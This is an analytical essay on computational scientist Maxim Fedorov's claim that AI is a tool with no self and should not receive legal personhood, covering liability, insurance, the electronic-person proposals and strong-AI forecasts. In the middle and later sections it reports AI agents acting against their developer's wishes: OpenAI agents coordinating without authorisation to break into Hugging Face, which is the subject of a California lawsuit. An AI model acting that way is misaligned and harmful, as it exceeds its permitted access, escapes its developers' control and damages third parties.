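# Maxim Fedorov on AI as a tool and the case against treating it as a person

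## Who Maxim Fedorov is and where he has set out his view

Maxim Fedorov is a Russian computational scientist. He sat on the expert group that wrote the first draft of UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, a non-binding text that member states adopted in November 2021. He holds that AI systems are tools that people make, with no self inside them. He thinks the law should give them no rights or standing as persons, and that the people behind a system should be held responsible for the harm it does.

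That summary is based on a small record. Most of it is one long interview that Fedorov gave in mid-2020 to the Russian International Affairs Council, a foreign-policy think tank in Moscow. The interviewer was Anastasia Tolstukhina, then a programme coordinator and website editor there. A single paragraph in a conference report adds his position as of October 2023.

### Career and roles

Fedorov trained in physics and chemistry, not in law or philosophy. Startup Village's *Maksim Fedorov*, an undated speaker biography, lists him as a doctor of chemical sciences and a "PhD candidate" in physics and mathematics. "PhD candidate" is a mistranslation, because a Russian "candidate of sciences" has already finished the Russian equivalent of a PhD. The doctorate is a higher degree. He is also a corresponding member of the Russian Academy of Sciences, the lower of its two membership ranks. His research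 applies machine learning and supercomputers to problems in chemistry and control.

He spent part of his career abroad. According to Skoltech, a graduate research university in Moscow, he was a group leader at the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences in Leipzig, then held a chair in physics at the University of Strathclyde in Glasgow, where he also directed a supercomputing centre. At Skoltech he ran the centre for computational science, and in 2020 he became vice-president for artificial intelligence and mathematical modelling. By December 2022 he was rector of Sirius University of Science and Technology, according to a photo caption from a congress of young scientists (Bogodvid, 2022).

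By October 2023 he had moved again, to the Kharkevich Institute for Information Transmission Problems, part of the Academy of Sciences. His exact title there is uncertain. A conference programme from that month lists him as director, while Startup Village lists him as acting director without giving a date. He was still at the institute in 2025, when he signed an article with that affiliation and no job title. English-language sources spell his name Fedorov or Fyodorov, and Maxim or Maksim. He is a different person from Alexey Fedorov of the Russian Quantum Center.

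Fedorov's work in chemistry influences how he talks about AI. When Tolstukhina asked about breakthroughs, he described a "chemical universe" of some 10^60 possible compounds, of which chemists have examined about 100 million. He said AI could be "our navigator" in that space and help to find drugs and materials. He was describing AI as a working scientist would, as an instrument for searching a space too large to search by hand.

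He was working on AI ethics by November 2019, when he attended UNESCO's General Conference as a technical expert in the Russian delegation. Skoltech's *Maxim Fedorov Takes Part in a Debate on the Ethics of AI* reports that he took part in the 21 November debate on whether UNESCO should write a standard for AI ethics. Russia was one of 44 member states that spoke, and support for writing one was unanimous. The following March, Skoltech (2020) announced that he would join the expert group that would write the standard.

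He held several related posts around the same time. He was executive secretary of a committee on AI ethics under Russia's national commission for UNESCO. Skoltech's president, Alexander Kuleshov, chaired the committee. Fedorov also belonged to a Council of Europe expert group on AI and advised the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development from the Russian side. He headed the working group on trustworthiness in TC 164, Russia's national committee for AI standards, and sat on the corresponding group of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC.

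In its March 2020 announcement, Skoltech described Fedorov as representing "the Russian professional community" in his UNESCO seat, but on its later career page it calls him the representative of the Russian Federation. In the interview he talks like a representative of the country, saying of Russia that "We were the only country to state clearly" that decisions on AI ethics should rest on a scientific approach. He therefore had a side in the UNESCO negotiations he describes, which is a reason to compare his account with the drafts.

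### The record, in date order

In February 2020 Fedorov and four co-authors, including Kuleshov, published an article on the website Digital Russia about international cooperation in developing and regulating AI. Skoltech lists only its title and date.

Skoltech dates the Russian original of the interview to 30 June 2020, under a headline that translates as "Artificial intelligence is not a Terminator and not a super-being with good intentions". The English version must be a little later, because its introduction refers in the past tense to a conference on trustworthy AI that Fedorov chaired on 1–3 July. The UNESCO group already had a first text, the *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), dated 15 May and written after about five weeks of online work. Fedorov was therefore discussing the recommendation while it was still being drafted.

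This interview is the best available evidence of what he thinks, because the words are his, though in translation, and he had room to develop his points. But some of the ideas came from the interviewer, Tolstukhina. She suggested that the people promoting "robot subjectivity" might be trying to avoid responsibility, and he replied "Absolutely" and built an argument on it. He clearly agreed, but we can't tell from the interview whether he would have raised the point himself. The interview also took place more than two years before ChatGPT came out. When he called AI a tool, he had in mind image recognition, navigation, transport and better sensors, which he named as the field's achievements so far. He said it had produced no qualitative breakthroughs.

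In November 2020 he published two articles with Yury Tsvetkov, Skoltech's expert on the international regulation of AI. "Ethical questions of artificial intelligence technologies: how to avoid the fate of the Tower of Babel" (a translated title) appeared on the sites CDO2DAY and Digital Russia on 11 November. "The ethics of artificial intelligence in UNESCO's work" followed on 18 November, for the Russian International Affairs Council. Skoltech again gives only titles and dates. Because the articles are joint work, they would show positions Fedorov shared, but not necessarily in his own words. The same Skoltech page has a short quotation from him about the limits of AI that learns from data. The quotation is undated, but the list of publications beside it runs to November 2020.

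Then there is a gap of almost three years, until 27 October 2023, when MGIMO, the Russian foreign ministry's university, held a conference on how countries were putting the UNESCO Recommendation into practice. The programme, MGIMO's *National experience in implementation of the UNESCO Recommendation* (2023), lists Fedorov as moderator of the first session, a ninety-minute session on AI ethics and global governance. Ksenia Pankova, who works at the MGIMO centre that helped to organise the event, reports what he said there in *Conference Results on "National Experience in Implementing the UNESCO Recommendation"* (2023).

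Pankova paraphrases his remarks in one paragraph and doesn't quote him directly. She writes that, in his opinion, AI should remain an object of law, because human subjectivity would be in jeopardy if AI became a subject. She adds that AI is a technology invented by man and can have no subjectivity, and that not all countries and experts agree, since corporations and others have interests at stake. Only the first of her sentences includes the words "in his opinion", but the rest also read as his views. The Russian version of Pankova (2023) is sharper in one place, where it uses *angazhirovannye*, which is closer to "partisan" than the English version's "other interested parties".

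The newest text under Fedorov's name is a 2025 journal article with two colleagues from the Kharkevich Institute, *Intellectual capital in artificial intelligence as a driver of technological potential in Russia* (Fedorov, Repin and Ignatyev, 2025). It is mainly about preserving the work of the institute's founders and putting it to use. In passing, the three accept that modern systems pass the Turing test, in which a machine succeeds if people cannot tell its conversation from a human being's. They want harder tests that would still separate machine from human intelligence, and they look for them in the visual puzzles of the Soviet cyberneticist Mikhail Bongard and in the institute's annotated collections of Russian text. They expect such tests to show differences in, among other things, the creative transfer of knowledge between areas and the handling of contexts that nobody has formalised.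 This discussion bears on what AI can do, not on rights or liability, and because three people wrote the article, it is weak evidence for Fedorov's personal opinion on anything else.

Searches in Russian and English found no interview or lecture from 2024 to 2026 on the questions Fedorov discussed in 2020. The available sources also don't document his views on today's AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out many steps towards a goal with little human direction.

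### The terms he uses

The central word in the interview is "subjectivity", which in English usually suggests personal opinion, bias or private experience. Fedorov is talking about the status of being a subject as opposed to an object, for which the Russian word is *subektnost*. A subject acts on its own account and can hold rights and duties. Russian has a separate word, *subektivnost*, for subjectivity in the sense of bias, but English translators tend to use "subjectivity" for both.

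The translated interview contains both senses of "subjective". Fedorov tells Tolstukhina that the UNESCO experts argued over "the subjectivity and objectivity of AI". Judging by what follows, they were debating whether AI is a subject or an object, not whether algorithms are impartial, as the English phrase suggests. Later he complains that other countries' representatives rely on their own "often subjective" opinions, using the word in its everyday sense.

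An object of law is a thing that the law regulates but that has no rights or duties itself. For example, the law settles who may drive a car and who pays after a crash, but the car itself is not liable. Legal personality, *pravosubektnost* in Russian, is the capacity to hold rights and duties in law. Human beings have it, and legislators have also given it to companies, which can own property, sign contracts and go to court. *Future of the Artificial Intelligence: Object of Law or Legal Personality?* (2023), a Russian law-journal article, presents this choice in its title. Lawyers have also suggested categories in between, such as the "quasi-subject of law" and the "electronic person". The phrase "quasi-member of society", which Fedorov attributes to his opponents in the UNESCO talks, seems related to these, but it describes a social standing and does not specify a legal one.

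Anthropomorphism means describing something non-human as if it had human traits, as when someone says that a chatbot is sulking. Fedorov doesn't use the term in the interview with Tolstukhina, but he says that people wrongly credit a stack of technologies with subjectivity. He blames this largely on journalists without a technical education, who write about a Terminator or a benevolent super-being.

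He also distinguishes weak AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks, from strong AI, which would have general, human-like intelligence. In 2020 he classed all existing technology as weak AI. He expected strong AI in 50 to 100 years, "if at all". According to Pankova, another speaker at the 2023 conference, Anastasia Parshakova of the Russian committee for UNESCO's Information for All Programme, made much the same distinction. Philosophers often use the terms differently. John Searle, who introduced them in 1980, used "strong AI" for the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind. Fedorov's distinction is about breadth of ability, so a system could in principle be strong in his sense without being conscious.

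### Three questions inside one word

When Fedorov denies that AI has subjectivity, he could mean that it has no conscious experience, that it is not an agent because it only passes on its maker's choices instead of choosing steps towards a goal, or that the law should not treat it as a person.

Legal personhood, consciousness and agency don't always go together. A company is a legal person, but nobody thinks it feels anything. A dog almost certainly has experiences, and it acts on its own initiative, yet most legal systems class it as property. A program that books a trip by comparing flights, dropping a plan that fails and trying another is an agent in at least a limited sense. That alone doesn't show that it is conscious or that it should be able to own property.

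Fedorov moves between consciousness, agency and legal personality without marking the change. When he tells Tolstukhina that technologies have "no subjectivity, no 'I'", he seems to mean consciousness. When he says that an algorithm's creator, not the algorithm, dictates our rules and desires, he is talking about agency. When he warns against attempts to "imbue robots with rights", he is talking about law. These claims need different kinds of support. There is no agreed test for consciousness. Agency can be judged partly by watching what systems do, so the evidence can change as the systems change. Legal personality is a decision for legislators, who could grant or refuse it whatever is concluded about consciousness and agency.

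Keeping the questions apart also explains an oddity in Pankova's 2023 paraphrase, in which Fedorov says both that AI can have no subjectivity and that human subjectivity will be in danger if AI becomes a subject. If the first claim is true, it is hard to see how AI could ever become a subject. The claims fit together only if he means that AI cannot be a subject in fact, because people invented it, but that legislators could still declare it one in law. On that reading, he is warning about a mistake people might make, and he could be right about it even if he is wrong about what machines are.

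## Is AI only a tool?

Fedorov made his core argument near the start of the 2020 interview, when Tolstukhina asked about a "digital dictatorship" of AI, a theme of that year's World Economic Forum in Davos. He thought the phrase was misleading. He said that technologies are ethically neutral and that people decide whether to use them for good or evil. He described AI as "a structured piece of code and hardware" that doesn't even "live" in one computer, because what the industry calls AI is a stack of technologies working together, and he saw no "I" anywhere in that stack.

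Fedorov attributed talk of an "I" largely to journalists without technical training, who write Terminator stories about "an entity that does not actually exist". He thought this did practical harm, because "we are missing some real threats" while high-level committees discuss strong AI. He compared this to the coronavirus response, in which he thought governments were wrecking their economies out of emotion and forgetting that a weak economy also shortens lives.

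Fedorov didn't list the real threats at that point, but two possible ones come up elsewhere in the interview: automated factories leave people without an obvious economic role, and people who rely on algorithms start to behave like algorithms themselves.

### Code, hardware and the missing "I"

Fedorov's description of AI as code and hardware is accurate, but it doesn't follow that AI has no "I". A biologist could, with equal accuracy, describe a person as a structured arrangement of cells, and nobody would conclude that the person has no self. The description also doesn't settle whether a system pursues goals. A chess program is code and hardware, and it still chooses its moves by how much they help it win.

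Fedorov needs a further premise, and he might use either of two. One is that experience depends on living tissue, so no program could ever have it. That would make his conclusion permanent, but many philosophers reject the premise and he doesn't argue for it. The other is that present systems lack something a self requires, such as lasting memory or a model of themselves. This is easier to defend, but it applies only to present systems. Fedorov seems to want the permanent conclusion, since he says that "technologies" in general have no subjectivity. Yet he supports it by saying that AI is "currently" a branch of information technology, which is a claim only about the present.

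Fedorov's point that AI isn't located in one computer is better than it looks, because if a chatbot had a self, it would be hard to say what that self was. It might be the file of trained numbers, one running copy among thousands, or a single conversation. But the difficulty of identifying a self in software doesn't show that there isn't one.

Others defend the tool view by starting from agency instead of materials. Margaryan (2025), a professor at Copenhagen Business School, wrote *AI is not an agent* in response to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had said on television that AI is an agent and not a tool. Margaryan argues that an agent must act with forethought and intention, regulate its own conduct and reflect on itself, and that current machines do none of this. This improves on Fedorov's argument because we can check actual systems against the list. But some items look easier to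 satisfy than others. A program that replans a trip when its first plan fails has at least something like forethought and self-regulation. One can reply that this is only an imitation, but then the definition seems to implicitly require consciousness.

### Neutral technology and the sat nav

In Fedorov's interview, Tolstukhina cited Harari's worry that people let the algorithms of Google, Netflix and Amazon dictate what they read, watch and buy. Fedorov largely agreed. He said that drivers follow their sat navs instead of their own judgement, even when the suggested route isn't the best, and that people feel compelled to respond when a message arrives. "We have become more algorithmic," he said, but he attributed the rules to the algorithm's creator.

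It's a good example, but it fits poorly with his claim that technology is neutral. If the sat nav passes its creator's rules on to the driver, it has somebody's choices built into it. "Neutral" can then mean only that the sat nav has no wishes of its own. That is true, but it barely supports the idea that users are free to use a technology for good or evil, because the driver never chose the routing rule. Chatbots are a clearer case. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, point out that companies chose the chat window and the use of "I", and that these choices create the illusion of a conversation partner.

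Creators also dictate less of what a large language model does than of what a sat nav does. An engineer can write a sat nav's routing rule, whereas a language model's developers choose the data and the training objective, and the training process adjusts billions of numbers to fit. Skoltech's page on its AI strategy, which Fedorov led, lists "difficulties in predicting the effects" among the features of the technology and includes the question of how to understand the "black box". METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes OpenAI agents that coordinated with one another, without authorisation, to break into another company's systems. OpenAI built those agents, but it didn't dictate what they did in the way an engineer dictates a sat nav's route. Fedorov's remark about creators may still be right about who is responsible, which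 is a separate question, but it is out of date as a description of how such systems come to act.

The incident also shows a problem with his complaint about imagined threats. Sorting threats into real and imaginary requires a forecast, and in 2020 a group of programs acting together against their developer's wishes would have sounded like one of the "fairy tales" he was objecting to. A smaller problem is that he offers no evidence that talk of distant dangers takes attention away from near ones, though this is plausible for a committee with a fixed number of hours.

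### Who treats AI as a someone?

Fedorov mainly blames journalists. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Inie, of the IT University of Copenhagen, mainly blame the companies, and fault the media mostly for letting them set the terms of the discussion. The companies' own writing supports Bender and Inie's view. When Anthropic announced a mathematical result in August 2026, it wrote that its model Claude "volunteered" to write up the findings and "was surprised" by them. A lack of technical education can't explain that wording. HSE University in Moscow described a similar event a month earlier as the use of a tool, writing that its graduate Dmitry Rybin "used ChatGPT to disprove" a longstanding mathematical hypothesis.

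Bender and Inie argue that words like "reasoning" and "hallucinating" hide a system's limits and encourage people to trust it too much. Such words also make the system the subject of the sentence, which leaves out the people who built and run it. Bender and Inie recommend describing what people use a system for, and asking what it is "good for" instead of what it is "good at".

Bender and Inie take part of their case from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 about researchers who named the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND. He wrote that such a researcher should call it G0034 and then see whether he could convince anyone that G0034 implements some part of understanding. McDermott was asking for a neutral label followed by evidence, and "tool" isn't a neutral label either. He also left open the possibility that the researcher would succeed. Bender and Inie rule that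 out when they say that even flawless performance of a task associated with intelligence would not make a system intelligent. They may be right, but showing that requires an argument about what intelligence is, and criticizing vocabulary doesn't provide one.

Dubrovsky, Efimov and colleagues are closer to Fedorov's view in their 2022 Russian article, *The fetish of artificial intelligence*. They argue that people have made AI into a fetish, a manufactured thing credited with powers of its own. They say that the owners of the big technology companies, with "their hired theorists", benefit from this. They also share Fedorov's worry that treating AI as a subject relieves people of responsibility.

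Their chief example is Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, who had argued that principles of distributive justice should apply to AI systems. The evidence against him is thin. Gabriel wrote that AI "shapes" social practices and that algorithmic systems "exert a strong influence" on people's opportunities, but the same could be said of a tax code without implying that it is a person. The charge of corporate interest is awkward because Efimov was a vice-president at the research arm of Sberbank, a Russian bank that develops AI.

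Dubrovsky and colleagues accept that AI differs from earlier technologies because it reaches into human thinking. They propose treating it as an agent, or "pseudo-subject", with simplified forms of purposefulness, reflexivity, communication and sociality, though they refuse to call it a subject. So even before ChatGPT came out, these philosophers, who share most of Fedorov's fears, had given up the view that AI is just a tool.

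David Dalrymple, an AI alignment researcher, objects to the tool view. On the podcast *Your Undivided Attention* he said that training systems to present themselves as mere tools without internal states means "training them to lie to us and lie to themselves". He thinks a system this capable must have formed opinions of its own, so denying its internal states is false, and training it to do so makes it less honest. This argument doesn't require that the system feel anything.

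The dispute depends on whether the systems have opinions. If they don't, the denial is true. Dalrymple infers opinions from capability, which Fedorov would reject, and deciding between them would take evidence from the systems' inner workings or from consistent behaviour across many settings. But Dalrymple does show that if a company has trained a chatbot to output "I am only a tool", the sentence is not evidence for Fedorov's view, and for the same reason a chatbot's talk of its feelings is not evidence against it.

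### "Only known data"

In the undated quotation on Skoltech's page, Fedorov said that AI based on data is "a closed system that systematizes and analyzes only known ..." and can accumulate errors, so nobody should entrust it with grading new knowledge. He then recalled Ptolemy, whose astronomy put the Earth at the centre, and Copernicus, who put the Sun there instead. He seems to mean that a system trained on the astronomy of 1500 would have marked Copernicus wrong.

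This view combines two claims, and the evidence from 2026 affects them differently. The first is that such AI only puts known things in order. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed, and it was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which software can check every step of an argument. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after confirming that the theorem matched the standard statement of the hypothesis and running the proof through several independent checkers.

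No training data contained that proof, though it rests on known results. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026), who ran his own check at the University of Waterloo, gives a census of the published theorems the proof uses. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years (quoted in Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). But human proofs build on known results too. Fedorov's own example, Copernicus, shows that someone can make a discovery by systematising known data, since he relied heavily on observations that Ptolemy and others had recorded and arranged them differently.

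He could answer that people did the part that mattered. A person asked the question, and Alpöge says he found the starting idea in a simpler setting and steered Claude to the right analogy before it far outpaced him. In the blog post *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Persiflage (2026) calls Alpöge adept at "sculpting" AI, but leaves open how much of his success came from skill and how much from better models and more computing power. This answer works less well for other results. Torres also notes that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October, most of them from a single prompt. Anthropic's August result was an unintended by-product of a request to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so nobody had asked the question that Claude answered.

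The second claim, about grading, holds up much better. Mathematicians accepted the proof because it passed Lean's checkers, not because Claude rated it highly. The checkers apply fixed logical rules that weren't learned from past mathematics, and they would apply the same rules to a mathematical Copernicus as to anyone else. Most sciences, including Fedorov's chemistry, have no such checker, so his warning still makes sense for them, though human referees also have a record of rejecting new ideas.

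A proof can also be correct before people understand it. Rubinstein's draft guide for human readers, written with the help of three AI systems, is 265 pages long and still reduces the result to thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove. If Claude is a tool, its users have a lot of work to do before they can follow what they made with it.

Some scientists in Fedorov's own academy have concluded that the word "tool" no longer fits AI. In June 2026 Alexander Sergeev, a physicist and former president of the Russian Academy of Sciences, spoke to the news agency TASS at the St Petersburg economic forum. AI "gives new knowledge", the online newspaper *Vek* quoted him as saying, "and we as scientists admit that we did not know it". *Vek* presented this as AI becoming the scientist's "equal partner", and the technology site Ferra.ru reported that the approach differs from using AI as an ordinary tool.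 Sergeev's quoted words are more modest, describing a researcher who creates an agent, sets the direction and obtains new knowledge through it.

Something can help produce new knowledge without being a partner. Galileo used a telescope to discover moons, for example. An AI agent differs from a telescope in that it can suggest where to look next, but that doesn't require us to call it an equal. Sergeev also said that scientists enrich AI and even "pay it" for the exchange, but they actually pay the company that runs it. Bender and Inie warn about this kind of slip. According to the academy's St Petersburg branch, Andrei Rudskoy, a vice-president of the academy, called AI a prosthesis for the head at the same forum. Both men were talking about AI as an aid to research, but they chose nearly opposite metaphors.

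### The forecast of strong AI

Fedorov's estimate of 50 to 100 years, "if at all", puts strong AI between 2070 and 2120. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, reports much earlier dates for AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, put the chance of such AI at 80 per cent and gave a median year of 2047. AI experts gave a similar probability and a median year of 2050.

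These forecasts are about different events. Fedorov didn't define strong AI in the interview, and the institute's question concerns performance at work, not whether the machine thinks like a human being. The institute's milestone is harder in one respect, because an ordinary person has general intelligence without outperforming nine out of ten professionals in every field. Strong AI in Fedorov's sense could therefore arrive first. Someone with a stricter idea of "human-like" could also hold that AI will reach the institute's milestone while strong AI still doesn't exist.

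So the survey doesn't refute him, but it makes his range look late, and the specialists' own forecasts may be too late as well. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, followed about a year later.

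### What "tool" still rules out

Fedorov could accept all of this evidence and still deny that AI has a self. A proof shows that a system can do mathematics, and goal-directed behaviour shows that something in the system selects steps towards a goal, but neither shows that there is anyone there for whom things can go well or badly. This reply is sound and close to what Dubrovsky and colleagues mean by a pseudo-subject, though Fedorov doesn't make it in the interview or in Pankova's summary of his 2023 talk.

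If Fedorov argues that impressive abilities are no evidence of a self, he can't treat the unimpressive abilities of AI in 2020 as evidence against one. That would leave him with the premise about code and hardware, which he never argued for. He could fairly say that nobody has shown there to be an "I" in the machine, but that is a weaker claim than saying there isn't one.

Calling AI a tool would also establish less than Fedorov wanted. It would still mean that nobody owes the system anything for its own sake, that designers needn't weigh its interests against a person's because it has none, and that "equal partner" can't be taken literally. But the system could still surpass its user, or pursue a goal in ways its maker never chose and would have forbidden. Fedorov dismissed the idea of an AI dictatorship because AI has no subjectivity, but a system without a self could still be dangerous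 in that way if it pursued a goal effectively and people couldn't stop it. Whether that could happen depends on what the systems can do and how well people control them.

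## Should AI have rights, and who answers for the harm it does?

Fedorov opposed rights for AI partly because he saw no "I" in the machine to hold them. He also made two practical arguments that should interest even someone who is unsure what machines are. He argued that legal status for AI would let its makers escape paying for the damage it does, and that people would end up oppressed in the name of protecting machines. He combined these arguments in one answer in his interview with Tolstukhina, but a law could prevent one of these dangers without preventing the other.

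### The maker keeps the profit

Fedorov called the problem with liability an "asymmetry of responsibility". He imagined lawmakers giving a computer rights and then punishing it for damaging errors "by pulling the plug or formatting the hard drive". In this scenario, the creator keeps the profit and the damage is "someone else's problem".

This argument is about incentives, as some invented figures show. Suppose a company earns 100 from an AI system. There is a 10 per cent chance of an accident that would do 50 of harm, and a precaution costing 3 would cut the chance to 2 per cent. The precaution is worth taking because it lowers the expected harm by 4, from 5 to 1.

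If the company must pay for the harm, it nets 95 on average without the precaution (100 − 5) and 96 with it (100 − 3 − 1), so it takes the precaution. If only the machine is liable, and the machine owns nothing, the company nets 100 without the precaution and 97 with it, so it doesn't take the precaution and the victims bear the loss.

Compulsory insurance can restore the company's reason to take care, provided the insurer prices by risk. Suppose the law makes the machine a legal person but forbids anyone to run it uninsured. Ignoring its own costs, an insurer that can see whether the company has taken the precaution charges 5 without it and 1 with it. The company is again left with 95 without the precaution and 96 with it, so it takes care even though the machine is liable. If the insurer charges everyone 5, the victims still get their money, but the company has no reason to spend 3 on the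 precaution.

| Who is liable (invented figures) | Company nets without precaution | Company nets with precaution | Does it take care? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | 95 | 96 | Yes |
| Only the machine | 100 | 97 | No |
| The machine, with insurance at a flat 5 | 95 | 92 | No |
| The machine, with insurance priced by risk | 95 | 96 | Yes |

The company's incentive to take the precaution therefore depends on how much of its own money is at stake, whoever is legally liable. The precaution costs 3 and lowers the chance of an accident by 8 percentage points, so it pays for itself only if the company stands to lose more than 37.5 in an accident (8 per cent of 37.5 is 3). A law that made the company put 40 into a fund for the machine's victims would be enough, but a fund of 10 would not. Even Fedorov's punishment could work if it cost the company enough. Wiping one copy of a program costs its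 maker almost nothing, but an order to withdraw a model that was very expensive to train would cause a large loss.

Insurance has limits too. Insurers price risk from past accidents, and a new kind of system has had few. The harm might also exceed what any policy would cover. Still, Fedorov's argument works against a scheme in which the machine alone pays, and the best-known proposal for AI personality was different.

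### Electronic persons in Brussels and Moscow

That proposal came from the European Parliament, which in February 2017 asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots, in the long run, the status of "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Parliament worried that if a robot had learned from its own experience, an injured person might be unable to show whose mistake caused the injury. It listed the idea alongside compulsory insurance and a compensation fund, and said that for the time being a human must be responsible.

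More than 150 specialists signed an open letter against the idea in 2018, and the Commission never proposed it. In October 2020, a few months after Fedorov's interview, Parliament itself declared that AI systems have "neither legal personality nor human conscience". The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its duties on the people and companies that supply and use AI.

Russia had its own version, a 2016 draft law that would have created "robot-agents" that owned property and were liable for their own obligations. Irina Filipova and Vadim Koroteev, of Lobachevsky State University in Nizhny Novgorod, describe it in *Future of the Artificial Intelligence*. The draft became known as the Grishin law, after Dmitry Grishin, who chaired the board of the internet company Mail.Ru and had founded a robotics investment fund. Grishin's business ties fit Fedorov's suspicion that corporate interests are behind such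 ideas, but the draft's Russian origin fits less well with Fedorov's suggestion that they come from "a different system of values and culture".

Filipova and Koroteev reject human-like status for AI. They also don't think company law can simply be extended to cover it, because people make every decision a company makes, whereas an AI system can make decisions after it has left its makers' control. They would keep most AI as an object of law and treat some more capable systems as "electronic agents", which could, for instance, make contracts for their owners. An electronic agent would have a few rights and duties, but a human would bear the final responsibility. This avoids Fedorov's asymmetry, but it also means the new status doesn't settle which human is liable.

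Gennady Uvarkin, who heads a Moscow law firm, thinks even this much is unnecessary. In a Russian article whose title translates as *Personal autonomy and the autonomy of AI systems*, he points out that a machine could pay damages only if it had property separate from its developer's (Uvarkin, 2026). Lawmakers can already use the company to separate property and attach liability to it, and nobody has shown that this fails for AI. He concludes that the only effect of electronic-agent status would be to free from liability the developers and operators who really caused the harm.

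This is Fedorov's argument in a lawyer's terms, and it's a good one. But if a company can do the job of an electronic person, it can also do the same damage. A developer can set up a subsidiary with assets of 10, have it run the AI system and let it go bankrupt after an accident. On the figures above, the subsidiary's owner would skip the precaution, even though the AI was an object of law throughout. Refusing AI legal personality therefore doesn't remove the asymmetry, because companies can already create it. Courts sometimes make the parent company pay, and lawmakers can require insurance, which is also the remedy for electronic persons.

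### Which human?

Fedorov says that the "creator" should answer for harm, but many systems have several creators. When a bank's model turns down a loan, one firm may have built the model and another adapted it, while a clerk at the bank followed the score. Trufanova (2025) uses the loan example in *Trustworthiness and Responsibility as the Key Issues of the AI Application* to show how a decision can end up with nobody to blame.

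Trufanova, a philosopher at the Russian Academy of Sciences, agrees with Fedorov that only a subject can be responsible and that AI isn't one. She adds that a machine doesn't care about being punished, so shutting it down as a penalty is pointless. She fears a technocracy in which machines make the decisions and nobody answers for them, so she wants AI to have "only an advisory vote" where people's lives and freedom are concerned. In her example, an AI calculates that a patient with sepsis has a 90 per cent chance of survival if the surgeon amputates the leg, and a lower chance if he removes only the toes. The surgeon may still choose to remove only the toes, because he understands what losing a leg would mean, and he is then responsible for that choice.

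This works for a surgeon with one patient and time to think. A clerk who approves hundreds of scores a day is formally responsible but has little control, and an AI agent may take thousands of steps without human approval. Trufanova says that humans mustn't approve the machine's decisions routinely, but she doesn't explain how to prevent this. She also says that developers, experts and officials share the responsibility, which is plausible as ethics, but a court has to decide how much each of them pays.

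The worked example suggests that the party who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost should be liable for it. With a delivery drone, the maker controls the software, the operator decides whether to install updates, and the customer chooses the load. If the drone falls because the operator skipped an update, holding the maker liable gives the operator no reason to install updates. Victims often can't find out which party was at fault, so the law can let them claim full damages from any of the three, who then divide the cost among themselves.

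California's suit against OpenAI is an easier case. On 16 November 2026 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that about 700 agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days. The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* refers to "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" and dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. It argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

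California's argument is close to Fedorov's but improves on it in one way. Fedorov held the creator responsible because the creator dictates what the algorithm does. California alleges that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably" and blames the company for running them anyway with too little protection. On this theory, California has to show only that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack, not that it chose it.

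The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and restitution. It also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged violations. That last demand addresses Fedorov's complaint that the creator keeps the profit. The California Attorney General's Office announced the suit in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), saying that the public shouldn't have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments.

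The allegations are unproven. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri on the steps the company has taken since the attack. Pusateri also said the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. If he's right, that is a reason for rules that cover the whole industry, but it isn't much of a defence for OpenAI.

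The case is little help in deciding who is responsible when control is shared, because OpenAI built the agents, ran them and set the test they were taking. It also leaves open which people inside the company should answer. In a separate suit over ChatGPT, the Florida Attorney General's Office also seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Fedorov wanted humans to answer for machines, but a company is a legal fiction too, and its shareholders may end up paying for an executive's decision.

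### The drone and the burning flat

Fedorov's other argument, which he made to Tolstukhina, is that attempts to give robots rights could lead to "a sort of technofascism" worse than any atrocity in history. He thought that once AI had rights, people would conclude that they should educate it and not hurt it, which would produce "a sort of juvenile justice for AI". Russian conservatives use "juvenile justice" as a hostile name for child-protection systems that let officials intervene in families, which may be why the prospect alarmed him. He thought robots would then defend the rights of other robots, and that a drone might burn down your flat to protect another drone.

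Fedorov's scenario is consistent with his view that AI is a tool if people decide to burn down the flat. He says the regime would be "controlled by a group of people". On that reading, the drone is a weapon, and the people behind it use the rights of machines as their excuse. If the drone makes the decision, Fedorov is telling the kind of Terminator story he had dismissed a few minutes earlier, and he is relying on the agency he denies to machines.

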